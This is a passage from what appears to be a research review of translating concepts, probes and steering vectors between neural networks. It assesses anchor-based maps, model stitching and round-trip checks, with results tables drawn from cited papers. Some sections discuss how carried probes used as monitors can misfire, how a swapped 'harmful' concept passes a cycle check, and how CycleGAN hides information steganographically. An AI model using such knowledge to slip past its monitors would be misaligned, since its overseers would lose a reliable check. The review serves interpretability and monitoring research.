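The last column of the table above shows most clearly what happens when the anchors differ in kind from the test inputs. Moschella and colleagues used 768 Wikipedia sentences that existed in all four languages as anchors, in place of translated reviews. They describe the results as robust, which seems fair for Japanese, where the score rose slightly, and for Spanish, which lost 4 points. But French lost 8 points, more than a quarter of its margin over guessing.

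The English row shows why a test with only one network would be useless here. When the source and receiver are the same, any anchors produce matching coordinates, so the score barely depends on which anchors are used. The choice matters only when the two networks arrange their representations differently, and then it matters most for whatever the anchors don't cover. Encyclopaedia sentences rarely contain complaints about products, yet they worked well enough as anchors for a coarse distinction between positive and negative. A rarer concept, such as sarcasm, would be a harder test.

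This experiment dates from 2022, and the later methods have not had an equivalent test. Svendsen and colleagues report no results with anchors from another domain. Their similarity measure depends on a mean and a covariance as well as on anchors, so a shift could affect it in more ways.

### How many anchors, and which ones?

A small set of anchors can work well if the anchors are varied. Moschella and colleagues tested word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) with anchors chosen at random, spread as far apart as possible, taken from near the centres of clusters, or drawn from frequent words, and got similar results. Anchors spread far apart preserved each word's neighbours slightly better. The 2024 paper varied how strictly it pruned similar anchors and got the best classification with a small, stable set.

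Latent functional maps have a clear advantage when there are few anchors. Fumero and colleagues used them to match English words between two sets of word embeddings and scored how high the correct word ranked, with 1 meaning always first. With five anchors, the maps scored above 0.8. For stitching image classifiers, an orthogonal map fitted directly on the anchors needed more than 50 anchors to perform as well as a latent functional map.

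The method gets this advantage by assuming that the two spaces have the same overall shape. Fumero and colleagues say that it isn't adapted to cases where only part of one space has a counterpart in the other. This would happen if one network had learned about something absent from the other's training data. The method would probably still produce matches for the extra region, and they would be wrong.

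Adding more anchors of the same kind doesn't fix a gap in coverage. Kordes and Dorent (2026), in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, draw their anchors at random and suggest that future work choose which items to pair, since in fields like medical imaging each pair needs an expert.

### Driving and landing with a borrowed encoder

Control tasks are a harder test, because each action affects what the network sees next. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) worked with agents that learn to play simple video games from screen pixels. They split each agent into an encoder, which processes the image, and a controller, which picks the action. They connected encoders and controllers from different agents with an affine map.

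They got anchors by replaying the same actions in two versions of a game or by recolouring the images. The CarRacing versions differed in background colour, camera position or driving task, and the LunarLander versions differed in background colour or gravity. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

| Game | Encoder trained on | Controller trained on | No translation | With translation |
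|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | Green background | Green background | 175 | 822 |
| CarRacing | Red background | Blue background | 22 | 809 |
| CarRacing | Distant camera | Green background | 152 | 714 |
| CarRacing | Green background | Slow driving | 148 | 764 |
| LunarLander | White background | White background | −413 | 19 |
| LunarLander | Red background | White background | −444 | 52 |
| LunarLander | White background | White background, weaker gravity | −276 | −242 |

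In CarRacing, changing the colour hardly lowered the score, while changing the camera lowered it by about 100 points. The slow-driving result is less reliable, with a standard deviation of 287. Relative representations did much worse on the slow-driving task, scoring 268 with the same encoder.

In LunarLander, the stitched agents all scored far below the 221 that an intact agent scores on a white background. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that a slight mismatch sends the lander off course and makes it crash. The score was just as poor when both parts came from agents trained on the same white background with different random seeds, so the shift in background can't be the cause. With weaker gravity, translation was barely better than no translation.

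After translation, matching frames had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92 in both LunarLander and CarRacing. Average similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether a system that acts on translated states will behave well, which is relevant to any plan to transfer a goal from one network to another.

These experiments don't test unfamiliar surroundings. The tracks were new, but each encoder ran in the kind of environment it was trained on, with the same colours and camera angles, and the anchors came from those environments too.

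### Inputs unlike anything in the anchors or the training data

Kordes and Dorent come closest to testing unfamiliar inputs. They connect an image network and a text network using only 500 image–caption pairs. They describe each item by its similarity to the anchors, then match a large pool of unpaired images and captions so that every item gets an equal share of the matches. Finally, they train a small encoder for each network to reproduce the result, which makes the translation learned rather than closed-form.

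The system was fitted on one of two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k or MS-COCO, and then tested on sorting 700 ImageNet photographs into seven categories. It got 89.9% right after fitting on Flickr30k and 93.6% after MS-COCO. Guessing would get 14%, and CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of image–caption pairs, got 98.4%. Another method, SOTAlign, got 87.5% after Flickr30k and 95.3% after MS-COCO, so changing only the fitting collection can change accuracy by almost 8 points.

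That's encouraging, but the categories were cat, dog, man, woman, mountain, shore and snow, which are all common subjects in captioned photographs. The pictures came from a new source, but their content was familiar, so the test provides little evidence about concepts that are missing from the anchors.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for anchors. This doctoral thesis brings together fourteen papers, including most of those above. It divides the methods into those that convert each network separately to shared coordinates and those that map one network directly into another. It argues that matching examples reveal a geometry that independently trained networks share, and extends the idea to brain scans of different people exposed to the same stimuli. The experiments support this for inputs similar to the matched examples. Applying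 the claim to dissimilar inputs requires a further assumption, which a few hundred anchors can't confirm.

None of these studies reports results on rare inputs separately, or compares orthogonal and affine maps after removing a region from the anchors. Nearly all of them measure accuracy, retrieval or game scores, and none measures the disagreement D for individual concepts under a shift. None tests a domain that is new to both networks and to the anchors, though this would be easy with Ricciardi and colleagues' set-up. One could join an encoder trained on green tracks to a controller trained on red ones, using only green and red anchors, and see whether the car stays on a blue track.

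## Do concepts carried between language models hold on new prompts?

Several groups have carried individual concepts from one language model to another and checked whether they still work. Nearly all of these checks use new prompts, but a new prompt can closely resemble the data used to fit the translation. The test is harder if the concept was left out of the fitting, or if the fitting data include no text of that kind.

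### Reading and steering need different rules

A probe uses its weights w to read a model's state, while a steering vector δ changes what the model does. For example, adding δ to the state while the model is running can make it reply in German. Both w and δ are lists of numbers of the same length, but they generally can't be carried from model A to model B in the same way.

Let M_AB be the matrix of the map from A's states to B's, and M_BA the matrix of the map back. A steering vector δ is a difference between two states of A. To steer B, we map both states forward, with B as the receiver network. The constant shift cancels, and the vector becomes M_AB δ. To probe B, we need the map back, with B as the source network, because applying A's probe, with weights w, to B's translated states amounts to using the weights M_BAᵀw on B's original states.

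Suppose B stores the same two features as A, but the second at ten times the scale. A's probe (1, 1) adds the two features. The reverse map divides B's second number by 10, so the carried probe is (1, 0.1), which gives the same sum. Applying the forward map to the probe would give (1, 10), which counts the second feature a hundred times as much as the first. The forward map is correct for the steering vector (1, 1), which becomes (1, 10) in B. If the map is a pure rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so both rules give the same result.

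As a control, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* swapped the rules for carrying probes and steering vectors between models. Probes carried into Gemma-3-12B by the steering rule kept at most 17% of the advantage over guessing that Gemma's own probe had, compared with 86–91% for those carried by the probe rule. Steering vectors carried by the probe rule were weaker than those carried by the steering rule in all twelve comparisons.

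### From Wikipedia to reviews and quiz answers

The same paper gives the clearest example of maps being used on text unlike the text they were fitted on. It fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 snippets of Wikipedia text. It then carried over directions for truthfulness, tested on true and false answers to quiz questions, and for sentiment, tested on Yelp reviews. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the target model's states on new Wikipedia text, but only 13–47% on the answers and reviews.

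The carried probes held up surprisingly well, keeping 81–91% of the target model's advantage over guessing. That measure somewhat overstates their success, because the original probes were close to perfect and the measure can vary little near its maximum. The carried probes kept 65–79% of the distance between the two groups' scores, measured relative to the scores' spread. Carried steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own vector.

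The measure also captures only ranking, since it is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. If every translated score were 5 points too high, the ranking would be the same, but the disagreement score D would be 5 on every input, and a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold might go off constantly. We therefore know that the carried probe still ranks texts correctly, but not whether the old threshold still works.

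The test prompts were a new kind of text only for the map, because the researchers had computed the probe and steering directions from other questions and reviews in the same datasets. A monitor would need both the map and the probe to generalise if it were used on a kind of prompt that neither had been fitted to.

How well a direction reads a concept is also a poor guide to how well it steers that concept, even within one model. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe direction changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference between the average "true" and "false" states. In Gemma, that difference was barely better than guessing as a probe, but it still steered the model's answers.

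### Some languages carry over and others don't

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted their maps on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Probes carried from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m did well on average across eight datasets, but some did poorly on particular datasets. These probes used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a state down into many features, few of them active at once. Without retraining, they beat randomly chosen features on most datasets but did poorly on the ones about code and language. Retraining them on the same carried features restored their accuracy, so the information had survived the translation but the probes needed new weights to use it. Two GPT-2 models showed the same pattern.

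In their steering experiments, Chen and colleagues computed a vector for each of 20 European languages in both Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b, then carried each vector to the other model. They counted how often the model replied in that language to 163 prompts that didn't ask for it. The table shows a selection of the results as percentages of replies.

| Language | 2b, own vector | 2b, vector from 9b | 9b, own vector | 9b, vector from 2b |
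|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues summarised the results by dividing the carried vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector and capping the ratio at 1. The ratios cluster near 0 and near 1, which is partly an artefact of weak baselines. In the 9b model, the model's own vector worked less than 10% of the time for nine of the 20 languages. French counts as a perfect transfer because the carried vector beat a very weak baseline, and Latvian counts as a complete failure because both success rates were 0 and 0 divided by 0 was set to 0.

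The split between languages is still real. In the 2b model, every language's own vector worked at least 19% of the time, which is high enough for the ratios to be meaningful. Carried vectors kept less than a tenth of the effect for eight languages and more than four fifths for six. The clearest cases are Czech, Bulgarian, Estonian, Slovak and Slovenian, where both models' own vectors worked 19–55% of the time but vectors carried in either direction worked at most 2% of the time.

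Languages that were more common in OpenWebText transferred better. We would expect this if the problem were the fitting data, which contained hardly any Czech text to constrain the map. But the two models were probably also trained on less Czech, and may represent it less similarly for that reason. Adding Czech text to the fitting data and repeating the experiment would distinguish between the two explanations.

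Something similar seems to happen with features in general. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the grammar but change the meaning. They called features that were active on every version structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and called the rest semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while many semantic features transferred very well and many others transferred badly. They point out that structural features are active more often, so preserving them does more to reduce the average error that the fit minimises.

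They also tried to carry vectors for following instructions, such as writing in capitals, between the chat versions of the two Gemma models. The results were weaker, especially from the small model to the large one. They tentatively suggest that this is because the vectors came from the last token of a chat prompt, near the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Those markers don't occur in web pages, so the map never learned to translate them. If this is right, deployed monitors could have the same problem, because they read states from such prompts. However, some of the vectors came from only about ten examples, so noise may be the simpler explanation.

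### Adding a new model to a shared space

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, give each model an encoder into a shared 3,072-dimensional space and a decoder back out. Translating from model A to model B uses A's encoder and B's decoder, so there is no need to fit a separate map for every pair of models. They trained the shared space on four small models, using web pages mixed with some instructions, code and maths problems. Then they froze it and added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by fitting only that model's encoder and decoder.

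One test by Kim and colleagues takes OLMo's encoded state for a text and finds the nearest of 3,600 candidate states from another model. On new documents from the same mixture, the nearest state belonged to the right text at least 99.6% of the time. On texts from nine other topics, such as refusal, toxicity and emotion, this fell to 61–69%, though the right text was usually still in the top ten. They attribute the drop to the many near-duplicates within each topic. That's plausible, but it means the test doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of harder choices. Testing on a pool of equally similar texts from the original mixture would show how much each contributes.

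Probes trained on the shared states of the four original models, one per topic, were also applied unchanged to OLMo. Their average score was 0.959, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.966 on the original models. Only the model was new in this test, since the probes had already seen other texts from the same nine topics. The maths topic wasn't entirely new to the encoders either, because its texts came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that was also in the mixture used to fit them.

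Several of the perfect scores are weak evidence that a probe detects the intended concept. The toxic examples are online comments and the non-toxic ones are news articles, so a probe could score perfectly by telling comments from news. Topics whose positive and negative examples come from the same dataset are more informative. On these, OLMo scored 0.970 for refusal and 0.968 for sentiment, but 0.863 for emotion and 0.853 for bias, where every original model scored above 0.95.

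The results also apply only to models that passed a screening. Before training, Kim and colleagues checked whether a linear map could match each candidate's states to those of Llama-3.2-3B. Five of the nine candidates, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, failed badly and were excluded.

### When the receiver has to keep computing

Putting a translated state into the receiver and letting the receiver continue from it is a much more demanding test than reading the state with a probe. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, did this with Pythia-160M as the source and Pythia-410M as the receiver. They scaled the receiver's states to length 1 and trained a linear map to predict them. The translated states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the real ones.

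They then inserted translated states at one layer of the receiver while it answered 396 questions that required combining several facts. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

| What the receiver gets at that layer | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Its own states, with no intervention | 8.8 |
| Its own states, removed and put back | 8.8 |
| Its own states plus a small amount of the translated ones | 9.3 |
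| A partial blend of own and translated states | 4.9 |
| Translated states at the right length | 0.8 |
| Translated states at their original length | 0.3 |
| Translated states from a different question | 0.5 |
| Random states of the right length | 0.0 |

The small gain in the third row is well within the noise (95% interval −0.4 to +1.3 points). Replacing the receiver's states with translated ones ruined the answers. The translated states were initially about 80 times too short, but correcting their length hardly helped. Putting the receiver's own states back didn't make the answers worse, so the replacement procedure wasn't the cause.

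In Zhang and Xin's table, states from the wrong question did about as well as states from the right one. This seems to suggest that the translated states don't carry information about their own questions, although Zhang and Xin take it as evidence that they do.

Even at a cosine of 0.97, two vectors of equal length differ by about 23% of their length, and the receiver works with an error of this size throughout the prompt. Zhang and Xin give no cosine for unrelated prompts, so we also don't know how much of the similarity is specific to each input. In the English model that Maiorca and colleagues used, unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.93.

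This experiment is limited because it covers only one pair of models and one layer, and the receiver got fewer than one question in ten right to begin with. It also has no separate similarity score for the multi-step questions, so we can't tell whether the shift to them made things worse.

Chen and colleagues' stitched Pythia model predicted web text worse than either of the two models it combined. Feeding translated states from the 70m model into the 160m model gave a prediction loss of 3.99, compared with 3.14 for the 160m model alone and 3.60 for the 70m model alone. The increase from 3.14 to 3.99 is equivalent to going from 23 equally likely next tokens to 54.

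Kim and colleagues got much better results when they replaced only the state at the last token and left the receiver's own states in place for the rest of the text. Across models, the receiver then predicted the same next token as it would have without the intervention 72–88% of the time, while two intact models agreed with each other 59–67% of the time. The last state mattered, because replacing it with zeros raised the loss by 4.5 to 8.7, compared with at most 0.4 for a translated state. But zeros are an unusually bad replacement, and a translated state from a different text, as in Zhang and Xin's experiment, would have been a fairer control.

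### New words instead of new texts

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, held out concepts. For each word t, they computed the change to a model's state that most increases its tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text:

v_t = Jᵀu_t.

Here u_t is the vector the model uses to score the word at its output. J is the Jacobian, averaged over many texts, a table of how much a small change in each number of the earlier state changes each number of the final state.

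Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two models' word vectors on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with them. Adding a word's vector to a model's state also makes related words more likely, so they compared how the carried vector and the receiving model's own vector affected 2,499 other words. Over 56 pairings of language models, the rank correlation between these effects averaged 0.78 in the middle layers. An unconstrained linear map reached 0.85, so the rotation achieved 92% of the linear map's correlation.

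The test words were new, but they were ordinary dictionary words, similar to thousands in the fitting set. A map fitted on "dog" and "horse" would need to generalize only slightly to get "goat" right. Removing all animal words from the fitting set would better test whether the map extends to unfamiliar concepts.

Murphy and Brostow came closer to this with image classifiers that had never seen any text. They fitted the translation on the names of almost 600 image classes, leaving out the closest relatives of the 120 other classes they tested on. The carried vectors pushed in the right direction for every pairing of a classifier with a language model, but with only 20–23% of the strength of the receiver's own vectors. About two thirds of the effect also went to closely related classes, so the vectors conveyed "some kind of dog" more than a particular breed.

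Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fit a linear map on the output vectors u_t alone, without any prompts. They report that the map successfully carries steering vectors for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy between models of the same family. Murphy and Brostow's comparison suggests that how well this works depends on the layer. A map fitted on output vectors reached a correlation of 0.68 in the middle and late layers but less than 0.5 in early ones, where a map fitted on the v_t reached about 0.85.

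### Does theory promise that the maps extend?

To explain why affine maps work, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that models with the same tokenizer and training data share one universal set of features, and that each model represents a linear projection of it. If z(x) is the universal description of an input, the source's state is P_S z(x) and the receiver's is P_R z(x), apart from constants. The map from source to receiver is then P_R P_S⁺, where P_S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P_S. As evidence, they report that steering vectors carried from a 2-billion to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model kept their effect, including one that made the larger model write about dogs.

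The hypothesis is explicitly limited to inputs with the same coverage as the training data. The derivation also needs an extra condition, because a projection to fewer dimensions loses information that the pseudoinverse can't recover. The formula is exact only if the receiver uses none of the information the source has discarded, or if that information never varies across the inputs. Otherwise the map may use one feature in place of another, as it used colour in place of shape with the coloured digits. This is most likely when the source is the smaller model.

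### What similarity predicts about function

High similarity between translated and real states is neither necessary nor sufficient for a carried concept to work. Truthfulness probes worked when the map explained as little as 13% of the variance, and Zhang and Xin's receiver failed with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Similarity averages the error over all directions, but each use depends on particular directions. If e is the error in a translated state, it affects a linear probe with weight vector w only through w·e. For example, if a state has 100 directions with equal variance, and a map preserves 13 of them perfectly and loses the rest, the map explains 13% of the variance. A probe that uses only those 13 directions is unaffected, but a receiver that has to continue the computation may need all 100.

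A carried vector can work even when it doesn't point in the same direction as the target model's own vector. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector but still had about 70% of that vector's effect, probably because most of Gemma's vector is unrelated to sentiment.

Similarity is more useful for ruling models out. In Kim and colleagues' screening, the models that passed picked out the right text among 4,096 at least 98% of the time, and they later shared probes successfully. But nobody tested whether probes would have failed on the rejected models, and a model that passes on web text may fail on Czech. To predict whether a concept will carry over to a new kind of prompt, researchers need to measure D for that concept on those prompts.

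## What does a round trip through the other network prove?

To measure D on a new prompt, researchers need a concept readout and a run of both networks. A round trip takes less work. Researchers translate the source network's state into the receiver's space, translate the result back, and compare it with the original. If the state comes back changed, the two maps have lost or distorted something. But a state can come back unchanged even when the translation was completely wrong.

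### Cycle error in both directions

The return trip needs a second map, B, from the receiver's space to the source's. There are two cycle errors, one for each starting point:

source cycle error: ‖ B(T(f_S(x))) − f_S(x) ‖

receiver cycle error: ‖ T(B(f_R(x))) − f_R(x) ‖

Maps are cycle-consistent if both errors are close to zero. Each error involves only one network's state, so anyone with T and B can compute the source cycle error on a new input without running the receiver.

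Human translators have long checked their work by translating it back. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, used this idea in a training method called CycleGAN, which can turn horses in photographs into zebras without any matched pairs of pictures. It trains one translator in each direction, along with networks that learn to distinguish translated pictures from real ones. Training against those networks makes the output look realistic, but a translator could still send each photograph to a random picture in the other collection, so Zhu and colleagues added a penalty on both cycle errors.

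The penalty rules out translators that send many pictures to the same output, but it allows a random one-to-one pairing, because the second translator can reverse it. If one translator sends photograph 1 to painting 7 and the other sends painting 7 to photograph 1, both cycle errors are zero, even if the two pictures have little in common.

### Swapped concepts come back intact

The same problem affects translations between networks. Let T* be the correct translation, let P be any invertible map from the receiver's space to itself, and set

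T = P T* and B = (T*)⁻¹ P⁻¹.

Then B(T(h)) = h for every state h, whatever P does to the concepts in between.

For example, suppose the receiver's state has one number for "harmful" and one for "urgent", and P swaps them. A calm request for a poison recipe should translate to (0.9, 0.1), but T gives (0.1, 0.9). The readout for "harmful" returns 0.1, so D is 0.8. The return map swaps the numbers back, so the cycle error is 0. It is 0 on every other input too, so running the round trip on more inputs wouldn't reveal the swap.

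Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, prove a general version of this for linear maps. Minimising cycle error alone keeps the directions in which each network's states vary most, but the matrix relating the two sets of directions can be any invertible matrix, including the swap.

They also tested cycle error on three image networks. They gave each network a sparse autoencoder with a numbered list of features, and translated a state by encoding it with one network's autoencoder and decoding it with another's. Autoencoders trained on matched images had a translation score of 0.728. Those trained with a cycle penalty instead of matched images scored 0.072, lower than the 0.137 for autoencoders trained with no link between the networks.

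Cycle error also poorly predicted which translations worked. The model that scored 0.728 recovered only 12% of the variance after a round trip. The other models recovered 40–60%, including some whose translated states explained none of the variance in the real states.

The way the autoencoders work suggests why. Suppose feature 17 means "wheel" in one network and "grass" in the other. A picture of a car activates feature 17, which the second network's decoder turns into a state for "grass". The second encoder encodes that state as feature 17 again, and the first decoder turns it back into a state for "wheel". The round trip succeeds even though the translation is wrong, because it mostly tests whether each encoder can recover the features its own decoder was given. The same would apply to any shared space in which each network has its own encoder and decoder, such as the one Kim and colleagues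 built for language models.

### Passing through a larger or a smaller network

A round trip that starts in the network with smaller states can be perfect even if the translation has nothing to do with either model. States in the language model Pythia-70m have 512 numbers, and those in Pythia-160m have 768. Almost any matrix that maps 512 numbers to 768, even a random one, gives different states different outputs, so a suitable return matrix recovers every state exactly.

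A large-small-large trip passes 768 numbers through 512, so affine maps must lose at least 256 directions. At most two thirds of the variance could survive if the larger model's states varied equally in every direction, but nearly all of it could if they hardly varied in 256 of them. Only this trip can reveal distinctions that the larger network makes and the smaller one has too few dimensions to represent. It can't show that the surviving directions mean the same thing in both networks.

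Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of trip for the language models they stitched. They fitted T and B together, minimising the equally weighted sum of the direct matching error in each direction and both cycle errors. The table shows next-token prediction loss on web text (lower is better). The percentages compare each loss with that of the model that finishes the computation.

| Models (small, large) | Small alone | Large alone | Small → large | Large → small | Small → large → small | Large → small → large |
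|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m, 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.62 (under +1%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 3.07 (under +1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma-2 2b, 9b | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.53 (under +1%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

The small-to-large percentages overstate the translation error, because the stitched network starts from the weaker model's states. Comparing the stitched network's loss with the small model's gives a rough correction. For GPT-2, the losses are 3.08 and 3.07, so the weaker source can account for nearly the whole penalty. For Gemma-2, they are 3.28 and 2.52, so most of the penalty must come from the stitch.

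The large-to-small results don't have this problem, since the source is the better model. For Pythia, the return map gives a loss of 4.21 on the large model's real states but 3.62 on states translated from the small model, so it works much better on the other map's output than on the states it is supposed to translate. The near-perfect round trip shows that the two maps fit each other, even though each is considerably worse alone.

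Training on cycle error makes this more likely. Suppose each network has a single feature with variance 1, and the two features have correlation ρ on the fitting data. Direct matching multiplies the feature by ρ in each direction, so ρ² of it returns. With Chen and colleagues' penalty, the best maps multiply by t instead, where 2t³ − t = ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, the fraction that returns rises from 25% to 78%. At a correlation of 0, it rises from 0% to 50%. The translation then writes the source's feature into an unrelated feature of the receiver, because the return map can recover part of it from there.

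Chen and colleagues found that the training penalty improved their results on web text. But it also makes a low cycle error weaker evidence, because the maps were trained to achieve one. The Gemma-2 pair had a small-large-small penalty of less than 1%, yet steering vectors for Czech and several other languages failed in both directions between the same two layers.

### Hiding a photograph in a street map

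The limit on large-small-large trips applies to affine maps. A nonlinear map can get around it in practice by packing extra information into tiny variations. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports this in a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed the area as solid grey, yet the return translator put the dots back in the right places.

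The translator had encoded the details in a fine-grained pattern that was nearly invisible in the map. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 was enough to do almost the maximum damage to the reconstruction, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Chu and colleagues explain that many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a map without the hidden pattern doesn't contain enough information to recover the photograph. The cycle penalty rewards the translator for adding the missing information in a form that is hard to see.

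Affine maps can do something similar when the receiver's space has room. Suppose T(a, b) = (a, 0.001b) and B(u, v) = (u, 1000v). The cycle error is zero, but a readout of the receiver's second number barely changes with b. Adding noise of 0.003 to that number changes the recovered b by 3.

This suggests adding a little noise to the translated state before sending it back, as a simple extra check. If the cycle error jumps, the return map depends on a signal too faint for most readouts to detect. For an affine B, no experiment is needed, because the largest singular value of its matrix is the maximum factor by which B can amplify noise. Neither check would catch the swap between "harmful" and "urgent", because a little noise doesn't affect it.

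### Translating embeddings without matched texts

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates text embeddings between models without anchors. A text embedding is the single list of numbers that an embedding model produces for a whole text. For each model, vec2vec has a small network that maps embeddings into a shared space and another that maps them back out.

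The training loss has four parts. The adversarial part trains translated embeddings to be hard to tell from real ones in the target space and in the shared space. The reconstruction part penalises the error left after an embedding is mapped into the shared space and back to its own model's space. The cycle part penalises both cycle errors, and the geometry part penalises changes in the dot products between the embeddings of pairs of texts after translation.

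Jha and colleagues trained their translator on passages from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They then translated embeddings of new passages and found the closest match to each among 8,192 real embeddings. The match came from the same passage 82–100% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

The cycle penalty could not achieve this alone. Removing the geometry part for one pair and keeping the cycle part reduced accuracy from 91% to 0%. Removing the cycle part and keeping the geometry part also gave 0%, so both seem necessary in this design. But training is unstable, which makes these comparisons less reliable. For models with different architectures, only 3 of 15 random starts reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed.

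The translators were then applied to tweets and medical records. On tweets, accuracy stayed at 80% or higher for all but one of the 20 pairings, though there were only 800 candidates to choose from. The results on medical records varied enormously. The table shows accuracy and the average cosine similarity between translated and real embeddings for selected results.

| Translation | Wikipedia-based text: cosine | Accuracy | Medical records: cosine | Accuracy | Accuracy on medical records with no translation |
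|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella → GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 100% |
| Granite → GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0.74 | 60% | 0% |
| GTE → E5 | 0.87 | 99% | 0.86 | 54% | 98% |
| Granite → GTE | 0.87 | 95% | 0.85 | 8% | 0% |
| GTR → E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.82 | 1% | 0% |

When translating from Granite to GTE, the cosine hardly changed, while accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. The resemblance between medical records makes the right one harder to pick out, but can explain only part of this drop. GTE and E5 are similar enough to compare their embeddings directly, which found the right record 98% of the time. After translation, accuracy was 54%, so the translation itself had blurred differences between the records.

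Jha and colleagues also ran a test similar to a concept readout. They compared each translated medical record with 2,673 disease descriptions and checked whether any of the ten closest applied to the patient. At least one did for 9–36% of records translated between models with different architectures, compared with 76–100% for a model's own embeddings. For topics of tweets, translated embeddings did about as well as a model's own. Jha and colleagues call their translator robust to unfamiliar text, which is fair for tweets but much too generous for medical records. They don't report cycle errors for either, so we can't tell whether a round trip would have revealed the poor translations.

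Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, showed that neither the adversarial training nor the cycle penalty is necessary. The method groups each model's embeddings into clusters and matches the clusters by comparing the similarities among them. It uses the matched clusters to roughly pair embeddings, fits an orthogonal map to the pairs, then repeatedly improves the pairing and the map. It reached 96–100% accuracy on the same kind of text in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar didn't test it on tweets or medical records.

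A round trip can't show whether an orthogonal map is right, because the map's transpose is its inverse and the cycle error is zero even for a random rotation. Dar's final map is only roughly orthogonal because it is an average of orthogonal maps, but any invertible matrix has the same problem if its inverse is the return map. Some of Dar's runs settled on a worse solution with about 90% accuracy, and a round trip through the inverse would not have distinguished them from the good runs.

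### Loops through three or more networks

A loop through several networks is a more demanding test if each map was fitted separately. Suppose the map from network 1 to network 2 swaps "harmful" and "urgent", while the maps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1 are correct. A state that goes round the loop comes back with the two concepts swapped, which exposes the error.

Errors can still cancel. If every map into network 2 swaps the concepts and every map out of it swaps them back, all loops look perfect. Flawed fitting data can have the same effect if all the maps share it. If they were all fitted on digits whose colour always matched their shape, they could all treat colour as shape, and the loops would still look perfect.

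Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, point out that separately fitted maps often fail the loop test. Going from one model to another through a third can give a different result from going directly. Their solution is to fit one orthogonal map Ω_m from each model m into a shared space and to translate from model n to model m with

T = Ω_m Ω_nᵀ.

(They write states as rows, so their order of multiplication differs from this section's other formulas, but the argument is the same.) Every loop now returns each state exactly, because each map into the shared space cancels with its inverse. This is convenient for users, but the design guarantees it even if all the Ω maps are random, so the loop test can no longer detect bad maps.

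The shared space can still improve the translations. Achara and colleagues tested two hard-to-align image models on a dataset in which 85% of the photographs had been replaced with outlines. Stitching accuracy between the two models rose steadily as more models were added to the shared space. This is useful evidence because accuracy, unlike loop consistency, could have gone down.

Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence of the same kind in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*. They studied models such as CLIP, which embed images and captions in largely separate regions of one space. They fitted an orthogonal map between two models on images alone, and it brought the models' text embeddings much closer together. A map fitted on photographs of pets also worked on a dataset of general objects. More flexible maps fitted the images better but transferred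 worse to text.

Gupta and colleagues also report that their maps are consistent under cycles and composition. The cycle result is guaranteed for an orthogonal map and its transpose, but maps fitted separately between several models don't have to agree. The transfer to text is more informative than either result because it tests the map in a region that the fitting data didn't cover. The procedure does use some information about that region, though, because it corrects for a constant shift using each model's average text embedding.

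### A round trip through English

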